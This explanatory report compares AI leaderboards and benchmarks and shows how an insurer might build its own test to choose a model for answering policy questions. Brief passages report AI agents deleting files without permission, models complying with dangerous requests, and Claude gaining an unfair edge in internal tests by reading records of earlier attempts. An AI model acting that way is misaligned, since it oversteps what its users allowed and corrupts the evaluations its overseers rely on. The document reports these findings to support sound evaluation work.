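In the spring, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the crowd's list but third on GDPval-AA, which tests professional tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from the same company, scored 27 points higher than Opus on GDPval-AA, which corresponds to winning about 54% of head-to-head comparisons. The lead is small, and the two lists are three weeks apart and don't use identical settings. Still, a buyer who tested only the crowd's top ten would have missed Sonnet, which was below 18th place on that list.

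The later versions of Claude Opus differ more. In April, Opus 4.7 was 24 points behind GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA. In June, Artificial Analysis had Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 121 points. Relative to GPT-5.5, that is a gain of 145 points, enough for Opus 4.8 to win about 70% of comparisons with Opus 4.7. But on Arena's text list, where Opus 4.8 has appeared since June, voters still ranked it below both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 in November.

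Arena's fact-checking gives a similar result for the same model family. In July 2026, Arena reported that Opus 4.8 was the most factual Opus model and that the previous best was Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The two versions in between were less accurate than both, though the crowd prefers them. Opus 4.5 is now 47th in the crowd ranking. Anthropic may have changed the models' style along with their abilities, and style would affect a chat vote more than a spreadsheet task.

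The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same score on this index, at 150.0 and 149.6, but GPT-5 is 113th on the November text list and Claude Opus 4.5 is 47th.

The top of the index also differs from the top of the crowd's list. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Models* had six OpenAI models and four Anthropic models in its top ten. The leader was an OpenAI model dated 3 September, the day Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted that model's release. GPT-6 Astra joined Arena's text list on 11 September, so voters had more than two months to judge it, but neither it nor any other OpenAI model is in Arena's top 15. Google's absence from Epoch's top ten is less informative, because no model there is newer than 3 September and Gemini 4 Argon reached Arena only at the end of that month.

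The index is no closer to the insurer's task than the crowd score is, because it averages over benchmarks, many of which test mathematics and programming, and helping a policyholder with a burst pipe requires neither. But it does show that two reasonable general rankings can put the same model dozens of places apart.

FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Its results overlap with the text list on only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, which isn't enough to show whether the two rankings agree. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives the model a score of 49.1%, the best in Anthropic's own comparison, and the model is eighth on the text list. A comparison with HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, would also need scores for several of the models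 on the November list.

### Why a strong correlation can be little help

Crowd scores could agree closely with results on a task across all 427 models and still be of little use for choosing among the best ten. The text list runs from Gemini 4 Carbon down to StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B, an early open model that struggles with simple requests. Almost any sensible test will rank those two in the same order. Such pairs raise the correlation, even though buyers don't need help choosing between them.

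Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose that results on a task rise in a straight line with the crowd score, with the same amount of scatter around the line everywhere. Let r be the correlation across all models. Let u be the standard deviation of crowd scores on the buyer's shortlist, divided by the standard deviation across all models. The correlation within the shortlist is then

r(shortlist) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

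This follows from splitting task results, measured in units of their own standard deviation, into two parts. The part that varies with the crowd score has a standard deviation of r, and the part due to everything else has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Shortlisting models by crowd score shrinks the first standard deviation to r × u and leaves the second unchanged.

If crowd ratings and task scores have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, and the ratings within a shortlist have one fifth of the full spread, then the part of the spread in task scores that the ratings predict falls from 0.9 to 0.18. The part they don't predict stays at 0.44, so the correlation within the shortlist is 0.18 / √(0.18² + 0.44²), or about 0.38.

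It is easier to judge what this means for a buyer who takes two models at random and picks the one with the higher crowd score. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that this model is also better at the task is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

which is 86% for a correlation of 0.9 and 62% for 0.38. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

The spread of scores on a real shortlist may be less than one fifth of the spread on the whole list. Scores in the top 15 of the November text list have a standard deviation of just under 10 points. If the standard deviation for the whole list is 75, which is probably low, the ratio is about one eighth. The correlation then falls to 0.25 and the buyer's chance to 58%. The starting correlation of 0.9 was also generous for any task that doesn't resemble everyday chat.

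The same arithmetic means that a weak correlation among leading models is not a good reason to dismiss the crowd score. If most of the models in Arena's comparison of preference with factuality were recent and strong, for example, their narrow range of scores would explain some of the weak correlation. A company choosing between Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite 4.1 8B, which scores 222 points lower, can trust the order much more than one choosing between the first- and fifth-ranked models.

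### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Models with similar crowd rankings can differ greatly in how often they guess, and the insurer wants its assistant to avoid guessing.

AA-Omniscience, another test from Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. The figures below come from two Artificial Analysis posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

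| Model and setting | Guessed when it didn't know | Text list, 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 2nd |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 1st |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 5th (high setting) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | not in the top 15 |

The crowd's ranking seems to fit these results fairly well, since the two models that guess least also rank highest. But four models are too few to establish a pattern, and Arena's fact-checking in July, which covered an earlier generation of models, favoured OpenAI over Google. The two tests also measure different things, because a model can know a great deal and still guess when it doesn't know an answer.

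Even if the crowd ranks the models in the right order, the size of the gaps between them doesn't predict how much their rates of guessing differ. Gemini 4 Carbon should get about 51% of the votes against Argon, but it guesses almost three times as often as Argon. Claude Opus 5.5 should get 47% against Carbon, but it guesses between four and five times as often as Carbon. If the insurer receives 1,000 questions and the policy has no answer to 100 of them, then at these rates Argon would invent 4 answers, Carbon 11, Opus 50 and GPT-6.2 Astra 59.

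Those numbers are only an illustration. AA-Omniscience covers general knowledge, whereas the insurer's assistant would be given the policy and told not to guess. Models may well differ in how well they follow that instruction, so the insurer would have to measure the rate on its own questions.

It would also need to count all the wrong answers, because a model with a low guessing rate can still make as many mistakes as one with a high rate. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses at 59% of the rest makes about 6 mistakes in 100 questions. One that knows 40% and guesses at 11% of the rest makes about 7 and leaves about 53 unanswered.

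### Voting sites for one kind of work

Some sites bring votes closer to a specific task by asking people who are doing it. Copilot Arena collects votes on code completions from developers in their own code editors, and SciArena collects votes on long, literature-based answers to scientific questions. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site for data analysis, modeled on both.

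On DSArena, a user uploads a dataset, describes the analysis they want and selects a model. The site adds a second model, runs both, and shows the two reports in random order without the models' names. On average, each report takes 28.5 tool calls and 12 minutes to produce and is 13 pages long. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

Claude Opus 5 came first on DSArena, winning 88.5% of its comparisons. It led GPT-5.6 Sol, in second place, by 133 points with a margin of error of about 60, so its first place is fairly secure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 followed. None of these six is in the top 15 of Arena's November text list. Most of that top 15 never took part in DSArena, so the two rankings can't be fully compared. However, Claude Opus 4.6 appears in both. It is seventh on the text list, ahead of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but ranks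 below both of them on DSArena.

DSArena's voters could also give reasons, and of the votes with a reason, 61% cited "more complete", 48% "more accurate" and 32% "better charts". Among votes that cited accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol came out ahead of Claude Opus 5. Sun and colleagues found that reports with more figures, more tables and a longer running time were more likely to win, after allowing for which models were competing. Some of this advantage is presumably deserved, since a longer analysis may include checks that a shorter one lacks.

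Sun and colleagues gave 500 of the comparisons to three LLM judges to see what happens when looks and correctness conflict. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report only 40.5% of the time, compared with 68% to 78% for the judges. With so few cases, the users' true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%. The comparison also favours the judges because they decided which report was more correct, so a statistician's verdict on the same pairs would be more convincing. Even so, there is little evidence in their votes that users could identify the more correct report when the other had better charts, although they had brought their own data and had good reason to want the right answer.

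The choice of judge also affected the order of the models. On the same 500 comparisons, the rank correlation with the users' ranking was 0.64 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. With only 12 models and 500 votes, noise accounts for part of the disagreement.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan et al., 2026) found that people voting on web search answers preferred those with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. It also found that models with web search did at least as well as models without it in ordinary chat, and significantly better on questions that called for a search. A test in ordinary chat could therefore miss a difference that matters to people who need current information.

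If the insurer set up such a site for its claims handlers, the voters and questions would suit the task. But the site would still measure preference, and a handler in a hurry might well favour an answer for its tidy table rather than its accuracy.

### What Arena measures besides votes

Arena itself has moved towards measuring whether the work gets done. In the agent ranking it launched in June 2026, each user works with one agent, and Arena draws the underlying model at random. Arena then estimates a model's effect as

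effect of model A = average outcome in sessions with A − average outcome if every model were equally common

The random draw matters because people who choose their own model might give the hardest jobs to the one they consider strongest, which would make it look worse than it is.

The first version averaged five outcomes: users' approval, their complaints, their corrections, how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. The last two don't depend on anyone's taste, but an agent can do well on both and still produce a useless document.

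Such outcomes are hard to define, and Arena has already had to revise two of its definitions. LMArena explains that the original score for accepting corrections covered only what an agent did after a user corrected it, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit, while one that made many had many chances to pass. Since 30 September, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. The score for failed commands had the same flaw, and Arena changed it on 12 October, which moved many models in the rankings. Differences between agent rankings from August and November therefore partly reflect the new definitions.

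By 13 August, the agent ranking covered 49 models and almost 1.8 million sessions. Arena (2026) listed the models that no cheaper model could match. Claude Opus 5 had the best results on this list, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and two settings of GPT-5.5. The list leaves out more expensive models with similar results, which may rank between them. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also the top two on DSArena, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 led GDPval-AA in June. The three comparisons use different people, tasks and scoring methods. None of the four models is in the top 15 for everyday chat. Their age can't be the reason, because the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are still in the top 15. The most likely explanation is that long tasks with tools require abilities that a short chat barely tests. Rankings of such work may therefore predict one another better than the chat ranking predicts any of them.

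That month, Arena announced that one overall ranking of agents was no longer enough, and added categories of work and the cost per task. Its coding ranking, based on about a million sessions, and the text list are both dated 22 November. Six of the text list's top 15 also appear, with identical settings, in the top 15 of the coding ranking or of its task-completion measure.

| Model and setting | Text list | Coding Index | Task completion in coding |
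|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1st | 7th | 6th |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 2nd | below 15th | 15th |
| Gemini 4 Neon (extra high) | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 5th | 5th | 8th |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 8th | 1st | 2nd |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 9th | 10th | 11th |

The rank correlation between the first and last columns is about −0.1. This is very weak evidence, because with six models a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.8 to 0.8 could produce it, and all six are near the top of both rankings, where range restriction is severe. But it is consistent with the other comparisons. OpenAI has no model in the top 15 for chat but six entries in the top 15 of Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), led by GPT-6.2 Astra in sixth place. Subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini 4 Carbon is also first when Arena counts only chat votes on software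 questions.

The choice of measure matters within the coding ranking too. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the overall index by 107 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is third, but Sonnet is slightly ahead of Fable on task completion. Much of Fable's lead must come from the other measures, such as praise from users. A typical coding task costs $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet, so a company that only needs the task finished has a good reason to consider Sonnet.

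Arena's October comparison, which found agents deleting files without permission, introduced a ranking for such failures called the Alignment Index. Arena names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best performers, but of these only Opus 5.5 is in the top 15 for chat. A preview of another safety ranking, released on 3 December, covers 15 models with downloadable weights. They complied with dangerous requests in 3.6% to 44.2% of test runs, depending on the model, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). If the insurer's assistant could change policyholders' records or issue payments, measures like these would be more useful to the insurer than more chat votes.

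## Can the crowd's votes be reweighted to match a use case?

A third of the votes on Arena's text list concern software, which the insurer's policyholders will rarely ask about. If the crowd's preferences on documents differ from those on code, the insurer could give the document votes more weight. Arena already sorts its votes into prompt slices, subsets that share a feature such as topic, language or difficulty.

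### Rankings for one kind of question

Arena ranks models within a slice by filtering out all other conversations and applying the same method it uses for the overall list, according to LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories*. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* lists slices such as creative writing and long queries, and LMArena added eight occupational fields in 2025. Arena has a separate list for document analysis, which is probably the closest match to the insurer's task.

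On some topics, the models rank almost as they do overall. Jung and colleagues ranked the models in the 2025 release on each of 53 topics and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, but fell to 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for data processing. Noise also lowers these correlations, but it is unlikely to explain the 0.60 when three topics stayed above 0.93, unless data processing has far fewer votes than those three.

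None of the eight Claude models in the release made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A company that works mainly with spreadsheets and tested only the overall top 20 would have missed all three. Jung and colleagues used a language model to explain why the winning answers had won, and its explanations for Claude's wins cited correctness and precision. These explanations are only suggestive, because the voters gave no reasons and the language model was shown which answer had won.

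A single model can also do unusually well on one topic. MiniMax M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30. Its win rate there was more than eight standard errors above its rate on other topics. Jung and colleagues searched many combinations of model and topic for large differences, but the largest of a thousand differences due to chance alone would usually be under four standard errors.

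### Letting the buyer choose the slices

Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets buyers rank models on the topics that matter to them. It organizes topics into a tree, with 8 broad categories at the top and 400 narrow ones at the bottom. Buyers pick categories, remove irrelevant branches and give some categories more weight than others. The interface then shows the resulting ranking, with each model's win rate in every chosen category. Clicking on a category or a win rate shows real prompts, so buyers can check that a label means what they expect.

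Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI models tried it in 45-minute sessions. Each chose among ten models for a scenario, such as a customer service chatbot for an online shop. One participant had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories they had selected. Another ignored a 100% win rate for Kimi because it came from too few votes. Several found subcategories they didn't need within a category that sounded right.

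The study shows that practitioners can use such a tool sensibly, but not that they choose better models with it, because nobody tested the chosen models in use. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may build an organisation's biases into the weights. A team could keep adjusting the weights until its favourite model came first, so it should settle them before looking at the ranking.

### The calculation

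The reweighting itself takes three steps:

1. Collect a sample of the deployment's prompts, sort them into slices, and record the share that falls into each slice k. Call this share π(k).
2. For each slice, find model A's share of the crowd's votes against model B, counting ties as half. Call this p(k).
3. Average the slice results using the deployment's shares: reweighted share for A = sum over k of π(k) × p(k).

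Statisticians call this direct standardisation. Huang (2026) applies it to rankings of AI agents in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* and stresses that both models in a comparison need results in every slice that is given weight. In one benchmark, an agent based on Llama had never attempted the visual tasks, so no reweighting could show how it would compare with the others on a mix that included them.

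The slices also mustn't overlap. Arena can put one message in several categories or in none, so its category results can't be used directly in the formula. For example, a request for a Python script that reads contracts might count as both coding and law.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A beats model B in 66% of votes on coding and 51% of votes on documents. An even mix of the two gives A 58.5%, close to the 60-point lead with which it entered the insurer's shortlist. If 5% of the insurer's prompts involve coding and 95% involve documents, A's share is

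0.05 × 66% + 0.95 × 51% = 51.8%

which is worth about 12 points. In 1,000 votes, A's expected lead shrinks from 170 votes to 35.

The insurer doesn't need to know its exact mix. A leads in both slices, so no weights could put B ahead, and another percentage point of coding would add only 0.15 points to A's share. But if A won only 49% of the document votes, it would still have 57.5% in an even mix and would fall just below 50% in the insurer's. The two models would tie with coding at 5.9% of prompts, so a small error in estimating the mix could change the winner. Huang suggests calculating how much the weights would have to change to reverse a result, which would let the insurer spot a case like this.

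The formula averages vote shares rather than point gaps because the two averages can put different models ahead, as in the earlier example of people with strong preferences.

### What reweighting costs in precision

Giving some votes more weight than others makes the result noisier. Each vote's weight, w, is its slice's share of the deployment's prompts divided by the slice's share of the crowd's votes. The reweighted result is then about as precise as one from this many equally weighted votes:

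effective votes = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose the crowd has cast 1,000 votes on A and B, half on coding and half on documents. Each coding vote gets a weight of 0.1 and each document vote 1.9. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 1,810, so the weighted votes are about as precise as 552 equally weighted ones (1,000² / 1,810). A's 51.8% then has a margin of error of about 4 points, so B could easily be the preferred model.

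If only 5% of the crowd's votes are about documents, the same 1,000 votes are as precise as 55 after reweighting, and the margin of error grows to 13 points. The insurer would do about as well to drop the coding votes and count just the 50 on documents. Telling 51.8% from 50% would take about 3,100 effective votes, or some 57,000 actual votes from this crowd. The 2025 release averages 98 votes for each pair of models. The Bradley–Terry model can also use each model's votes against other opponents, which helps, but not enough to detect a difference this small.

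The same problem affects results that don't come from votes. Huang reweighted SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from 12 code repositories, so that every repository counted equally. One of the two agents tied for first place fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, behind the new leader at 78.0%. The gap between agents changed by at least two percentage points in 31 of the 45 pairs among the top ten. Yet Huang counted only 5 of the 45 comparisons as settled, and none had a clear winner after allowing for the number of comparisons, so the new order was no better established than the old one.

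### Predicting a ranking for each prompt

Narrow use cases receive few votes. Questions about SQL, a database query language, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that a stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such questions, which means collecting around a million votes in total. They instead train a language model to read a prompt and predict how the crowd would rank the models on it.

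They started with small open language models of between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. They replaced the part that produces words with one that produces a strength for each of 130 AI models, so that the Bradley–Terry formula now depends on the prompt, z:

P(A beats B on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A, z) − s(B, z))))

Training on up to 1.5 million Arena votes adjusted the strengths to make those votes as probable as possible. A vote on one prompt also affects the model's predictions for related prompts, such as other questions about databases. The model predicted 41,507 votes it hadn't seen much better than the overall ranking did.

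To rank models for a deployment, the software predicts the result for each pair of models on every prompt in a sample, averages each pair's predictions, and fits one ranking to the averages. For Arena's mathematics and Chinese-language prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the ranking based on actual votes. The insurer could try this with 250 questions from policyholders, without collecting new votes. But the test prompts came from Arena, and predictions may be less accurate for questions with an insurance policy attached.

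One version also uses the "both are bad" votes. It imagines a third option with a strength of zero and sets

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + e^s(A, z) + e^s(B, z))

Voters would reject both models about 14% of the time if each had a strength of 1.1, and a third of the time if each had a strength of zero. A model's strength therefore partly reflects whether it is good enough, as well as whether it beats its rivals, but voters set that standard, not the insurer.

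Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on live voters in January 2025. They built routers, programs that send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength, and entered four of them on Arena under the same rules as any other model. The best scored 1,389, compared with 1,364 for the strongest single model the routers could choose, a lead that means about 54% of the votes. Picking the best of four versions probably overstates the lead a little, especially as a 1.5-billion-parameter version beat the larger ones for no clear reason, but all four beat the strongest single model. When each system was judged on its own worst category, the best router led by 51 points, so routing seems to help most by avoiding a model's weak subjects.

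On LiveBench, which has 1,000 questions with checkable answers, the largest router scored 59.3, barely above the 59.2 of the best single model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the router had no information about which answers were correct. One of the models it could have picked, a version of GPT-4o near the top of Arena at the time, scored 49.4. So the votes contain some information about correctness, and predictions for each prompt can extract it.

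Arena now offers its own router, Max. Arena's *Introducing Max* reports that the router draws on more than five million votes and ranked first on the overall list with a score of 1,500. A faster version scored 1,495 and began answering over 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Arena says Max also matches current top models on benchmarks with fixed questions, though it wasn't built for them.

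### Knowing the prompt and knowing the person

Votes reweighted to match the insurer's prompts still reflect other people's tastes. Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much a router could gain from knowing the prompt, the user or both. They took 4,916 Arena prompts, each answered by ten models, and simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from their statistical model of Arena's votes. They calculated how often each user would prefer a router's choice to the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. All the figures below come from the statistical model, as there was no live trial and nobody voted on the routers' choices.

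| What the router knows | Predicted win rate, choosing among ten finished answers | Predicted win rate, choosing a model before it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 54% | 50% |
| The user's tastes, known exactly | – | 55% |
| Both, with tastes known exactly | 65% | 56% |
| Both, with tastes learned from 40 past choices | 60% | 54% |

Choosing a model from the prompt alone helps only a little, partly because the router still picks Gemini for 61% of prompts. Some of the gain also comes from having ten answers to choose from, whichever models wrote them. When Fradkin and colleagues gave the same router ten answers from Gemini, its predicted win rate was 56%, slightly higher than with ten different models. Using different models helped only when the router had information about the user.

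Generating ten answers and discarding nine is expensive, so the right-hand column is closer to what a business could afford. In that column, prompt information alone does no better than a coin toss. The routers in the live test by Frick and colleagues also chose before seeing any answers and did better, at 54%, but they had more than ten times as much training data and 34 models to choose from. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that much of the shortfall comes from their own forecasts. When they replaced those forecasts with each model's average over four answers to the same prompt, the rule captured 47% of the prompt router's gain, up from 5%. A better predictor could therefore probably beat 50%, but the live result suggests that the improvement would be modest.

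The figures that rely on knowing the user are more doubtful, because they depend on users having lasting tastes, which Arena's votes can't confirm. Satisfying a user's tastes can also mean choosing weaker models. The router with information about both the prompt and the user picked models that averaged 63 on an index of benchmark scores, compared with 70 for Gemini.

The insurer may not need several models to cater for different tastes. Fradkin and colleagues wrote simulated users' preferences, such as short answers or tables, into Gemini's instructions. Gemini then had a predicted win rate of 68%, compared with 65% for the ten-model router on the same prompts. Much of that came from adding links, which raise the predicted win rate whether or not they work. When links were given no value, Gemini scored 61% and the router 64%, though asking one model for shorter answers is still much simpler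 than running ten.

There is some evidence from real votes that preferences depend on the voter even when the topic is the same. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 108,176 comparisons on a voting platform run by the data company Scale, which knew contributors' job titles from their CVs. Profession helped predict which model people preferred, even after adjusting for the prompt's topic. On coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did.

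The effect of profession is statistically clear but may be small. The test statistic was 305, compared with about 209 expected if profession made no difference, but with over 100,000 comparisons even a small effect could produce that gap. If some contributors voted many times, their personal tastes could also look like an effect of their profession. Even so, an insurer can't assume that other people's votes on insurance questions would match those of the claims handlers who will use the assistant.

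In principle, the formula can weight votes by who cast them as well as by prompt. Each cell would combine a topic with a group, such as document questions from people over 55, and the weights would come from the insurer's customer records. Prolific could weight HUMAINE to the census because it knew its participants' ages. The 2025 release doesn't identify its voters, as Moondra and colleagues point out, so the insurer can weight those votes by language or topic but not by age or occupation. Dividing the votes further would also leave fewer in each cell. Even with full records on the voters, reweighting couldn't correct for kinds of people or prompts that are missing from the data.

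### A criterion nobody voted on

A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs, so A's share stays between 51% and 66% whatever mix the insurer chooses. The result is still a share of preferences. If the voters on document questions missed A's false promises of cover, reweighting their votes would not reveal them.

The LiveBench result suggests that the votes contain some information about correctness, so an analyst might try to extract more. In Fradkin and colleagues' choice model, the insurer could set the value of emoji to zero, raise the value of accuracy and recalculate which AI model it should prefer. That would bring the ranking closer to the insurer's criterion, but the new information would come from the LLM judge's accuracy grades, which were based on general facts, not one customer's policy.

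Jung and colleagues would like users of their interface to choose a measure for each slice, such as correctness for mathematics and preference for creative writing. Arena's release contains only preferences, so someone would first have to grade the mathematics answers.

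## How is an evaluation for one use case built?

To find out which model answers its policyholders correctly, the insurer has to give both models the policyholders' questions and grade the answers. This is a task-specific evaluation, a test that uses the kind of inputs a particular deployment receives and grades the outputs by that deployment's criterion.

Official guidance covers only part of the work. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide for organisations that test language models, including those that deploy them. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. It is limited to automated benchmarks, which NIST says can't meet every objective. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026),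 an international network of government AI institutes, expressly leaves out how to build an evaluation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, is more practical. It is written for software teams, but most of its advice suits an insurer too.

### Choosing the questions

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, such as those in bug reports and support queues. That works well early in development, when a single change can make a large difference, but it is a poor way to choose between two models. Past failures are harder than ordinary questions. They also come from whichever assistant the insurer was using at the time, so testing on them favours any model with different weaknesses.

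For a fair comparison, the insurer should draw questions at random from its recent records and remove personal details. It can first sort the records by kind of question and by how serious a wrong answer would be, then draw more questions from the groups where mistakes are more serious. A test of 620 questions might be divided like this, using invented shares.

| Kind of question | Share of real questions | Cases in the test | Cost of a wrong answer |
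|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as how to renew | 60% | 220 | Low |
| Whether the policy covers something | 30% | 200 | High |
| Matters the policy doesn't settle | 10% | 200 | High if the model guesses |

A purely random sample would include only 62 questions of the last kind. If a model guessed on 10% of them, the margin of error would be about 7.5 points, compared with 4 points for 200 questions. For an overall result, the insurer weights each group by its real share of questions and by the cost of mistakes in that group.

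The test also needs questions the policy does answer, since a model that always replied "the policy doesn't say" would otherwise get full marks. When Anthropic tested web search in its own chatbot, it similarly needed both questions that called for a search and questions that didn't, and it took many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

### How many cases are enough?

Both models should answer the same questions. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, gives no information about which is better, so what matters is how often their results differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of cases. For pass-or-fail grades and one answer per question, it becomes

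n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here d is the share of cases on which the two models' results differ, and δ is the gap in pass rates that the insurer wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a winner between equally good models to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ. The difference between the two models' results on each case is 1, 0 or −1, and d − δ² is the variance of that difference.

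If the models' results differ on 20% of cases and the insurer wants to detect a 5-point gap, it needs 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620 cases. In a typical test of that size, the models would get the same result on 496 cases, and the better model would outperform the other on about 78 of the remaining 124 and do worse on about 46.

| Gap to detect | Results differ on 10% of cases | 20% | 30% |
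|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The insurer can estimate d from a pilot of about 100 questions. It also has to make a business decision about how small a gap is worth detecting. A 5-point gap means 50 more good answers per 1,000, which may or may not justify a more expensive model.

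Small tests can reliably detect only large differences. Rearranged and slightly simplified, the formula gives the smallest gap a test will reliably detect as 2.8 × √(d/n), the form used in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026). With 50 cases and results that differ on 20% of them, that is about 18 points. The test might still detect a smaller gap, but it would miss it more often. Even a few hundred cases may not be enough to distinguish the top systems. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a test with 322 items, the top five trained systems disagree on only 3.6% of items. At a stricter 1% error level, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8.

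Using the same questions for both models can save a lot of work. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that a typical comparison needed less than half as many cases as a formula for separate sets of questions gives. (Kotawala attributes this formula to Miller, but Miller also has a version for shared questions, which is the formula given earlier.) Kotawala also warns that common sample-size calculators are built for separate groups, and that users who apply the usual adjustment for shared questions can end up with half the number they need, such as 515 cases instead of 1,028.

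Comparing more models takes more cases, because each extra comparison is another chance for a model to look better by luck. With three candidates, a simple correction for the three pairwise comparisons raises the number of cases needed from 620 to about 830.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same policy document aren't, because a model that misreads one clause may get several of them wrong. If there are m questions from each source, the number of cases must grow by a factor of

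1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how alike the results from one source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. When comparing two models, the relevant results are the differences between them.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. A score based on 100 problems from 100 templates typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. Here ρ was 0.74, so by the formula those 100 problems gave only as much information as 13 independent ones. On coding tasks grouped by software project, ρ was typically about 0.03. Questions about one policy are probably less alike than variations on a maths problem. But even if ρ were only 0.1, asking ten questions on each policy would nearly double the number of cases needed, from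 620 to about 1,180. Drawing one question from each of 620 policies avoids this increase.

### Writing the criterion and the limits

Claims staff should write the criterion because they know which mistakes lead to disputes. Under a first version, an answer might pass if everything in it about cover agrees with the policy and it includes any exclusion that changes the result. If the policy doesn't settle the question, the answer would have to say so.

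Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it. The insurer can check this by having two claims handlers grade the same 100 answers. As with the crowd and LMSYS's experts, a high rate of agreement can mean little when most answers get the same verdict. Suppose each handler fails ten answers, but only five are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them failed. The insurer would then need to rewrite the criterion, starting with the ten disputed answers.

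Each case should also have a reference answer that passes, which shows that the question is answerable and that the grading works. Grading can be too strict. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a research test, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%.

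As with the weights for topics, the insurer should set its limits on cost, speed and risk before it sees any results. Some limits concern rare events, and for these a clean record proves less than it seems to. If a model makes no false promises of cover in 100 cases, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula generally makes error bars too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. After n cases without a failure, its upper limit is

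3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 100 clean cases, the upper limit is 3.7%, so the model could still make up to 37 false promises in every 1,000 such questions. The insurer would need about 380 clean cases to lower this limit to 1%.

### Running the models

The test should use the whole system policyholders will use, with the same instructions, document search and safety checks, because a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models scored significantly higher on the coding test of that name after a February 2026 upgrade to the software, environment and token limits Epoch used to run it. An insurer that tested the models on their own could pick one that does worse in its system.

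Each run should start with nothing left over from earlier runs. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading records of earlier attempts.

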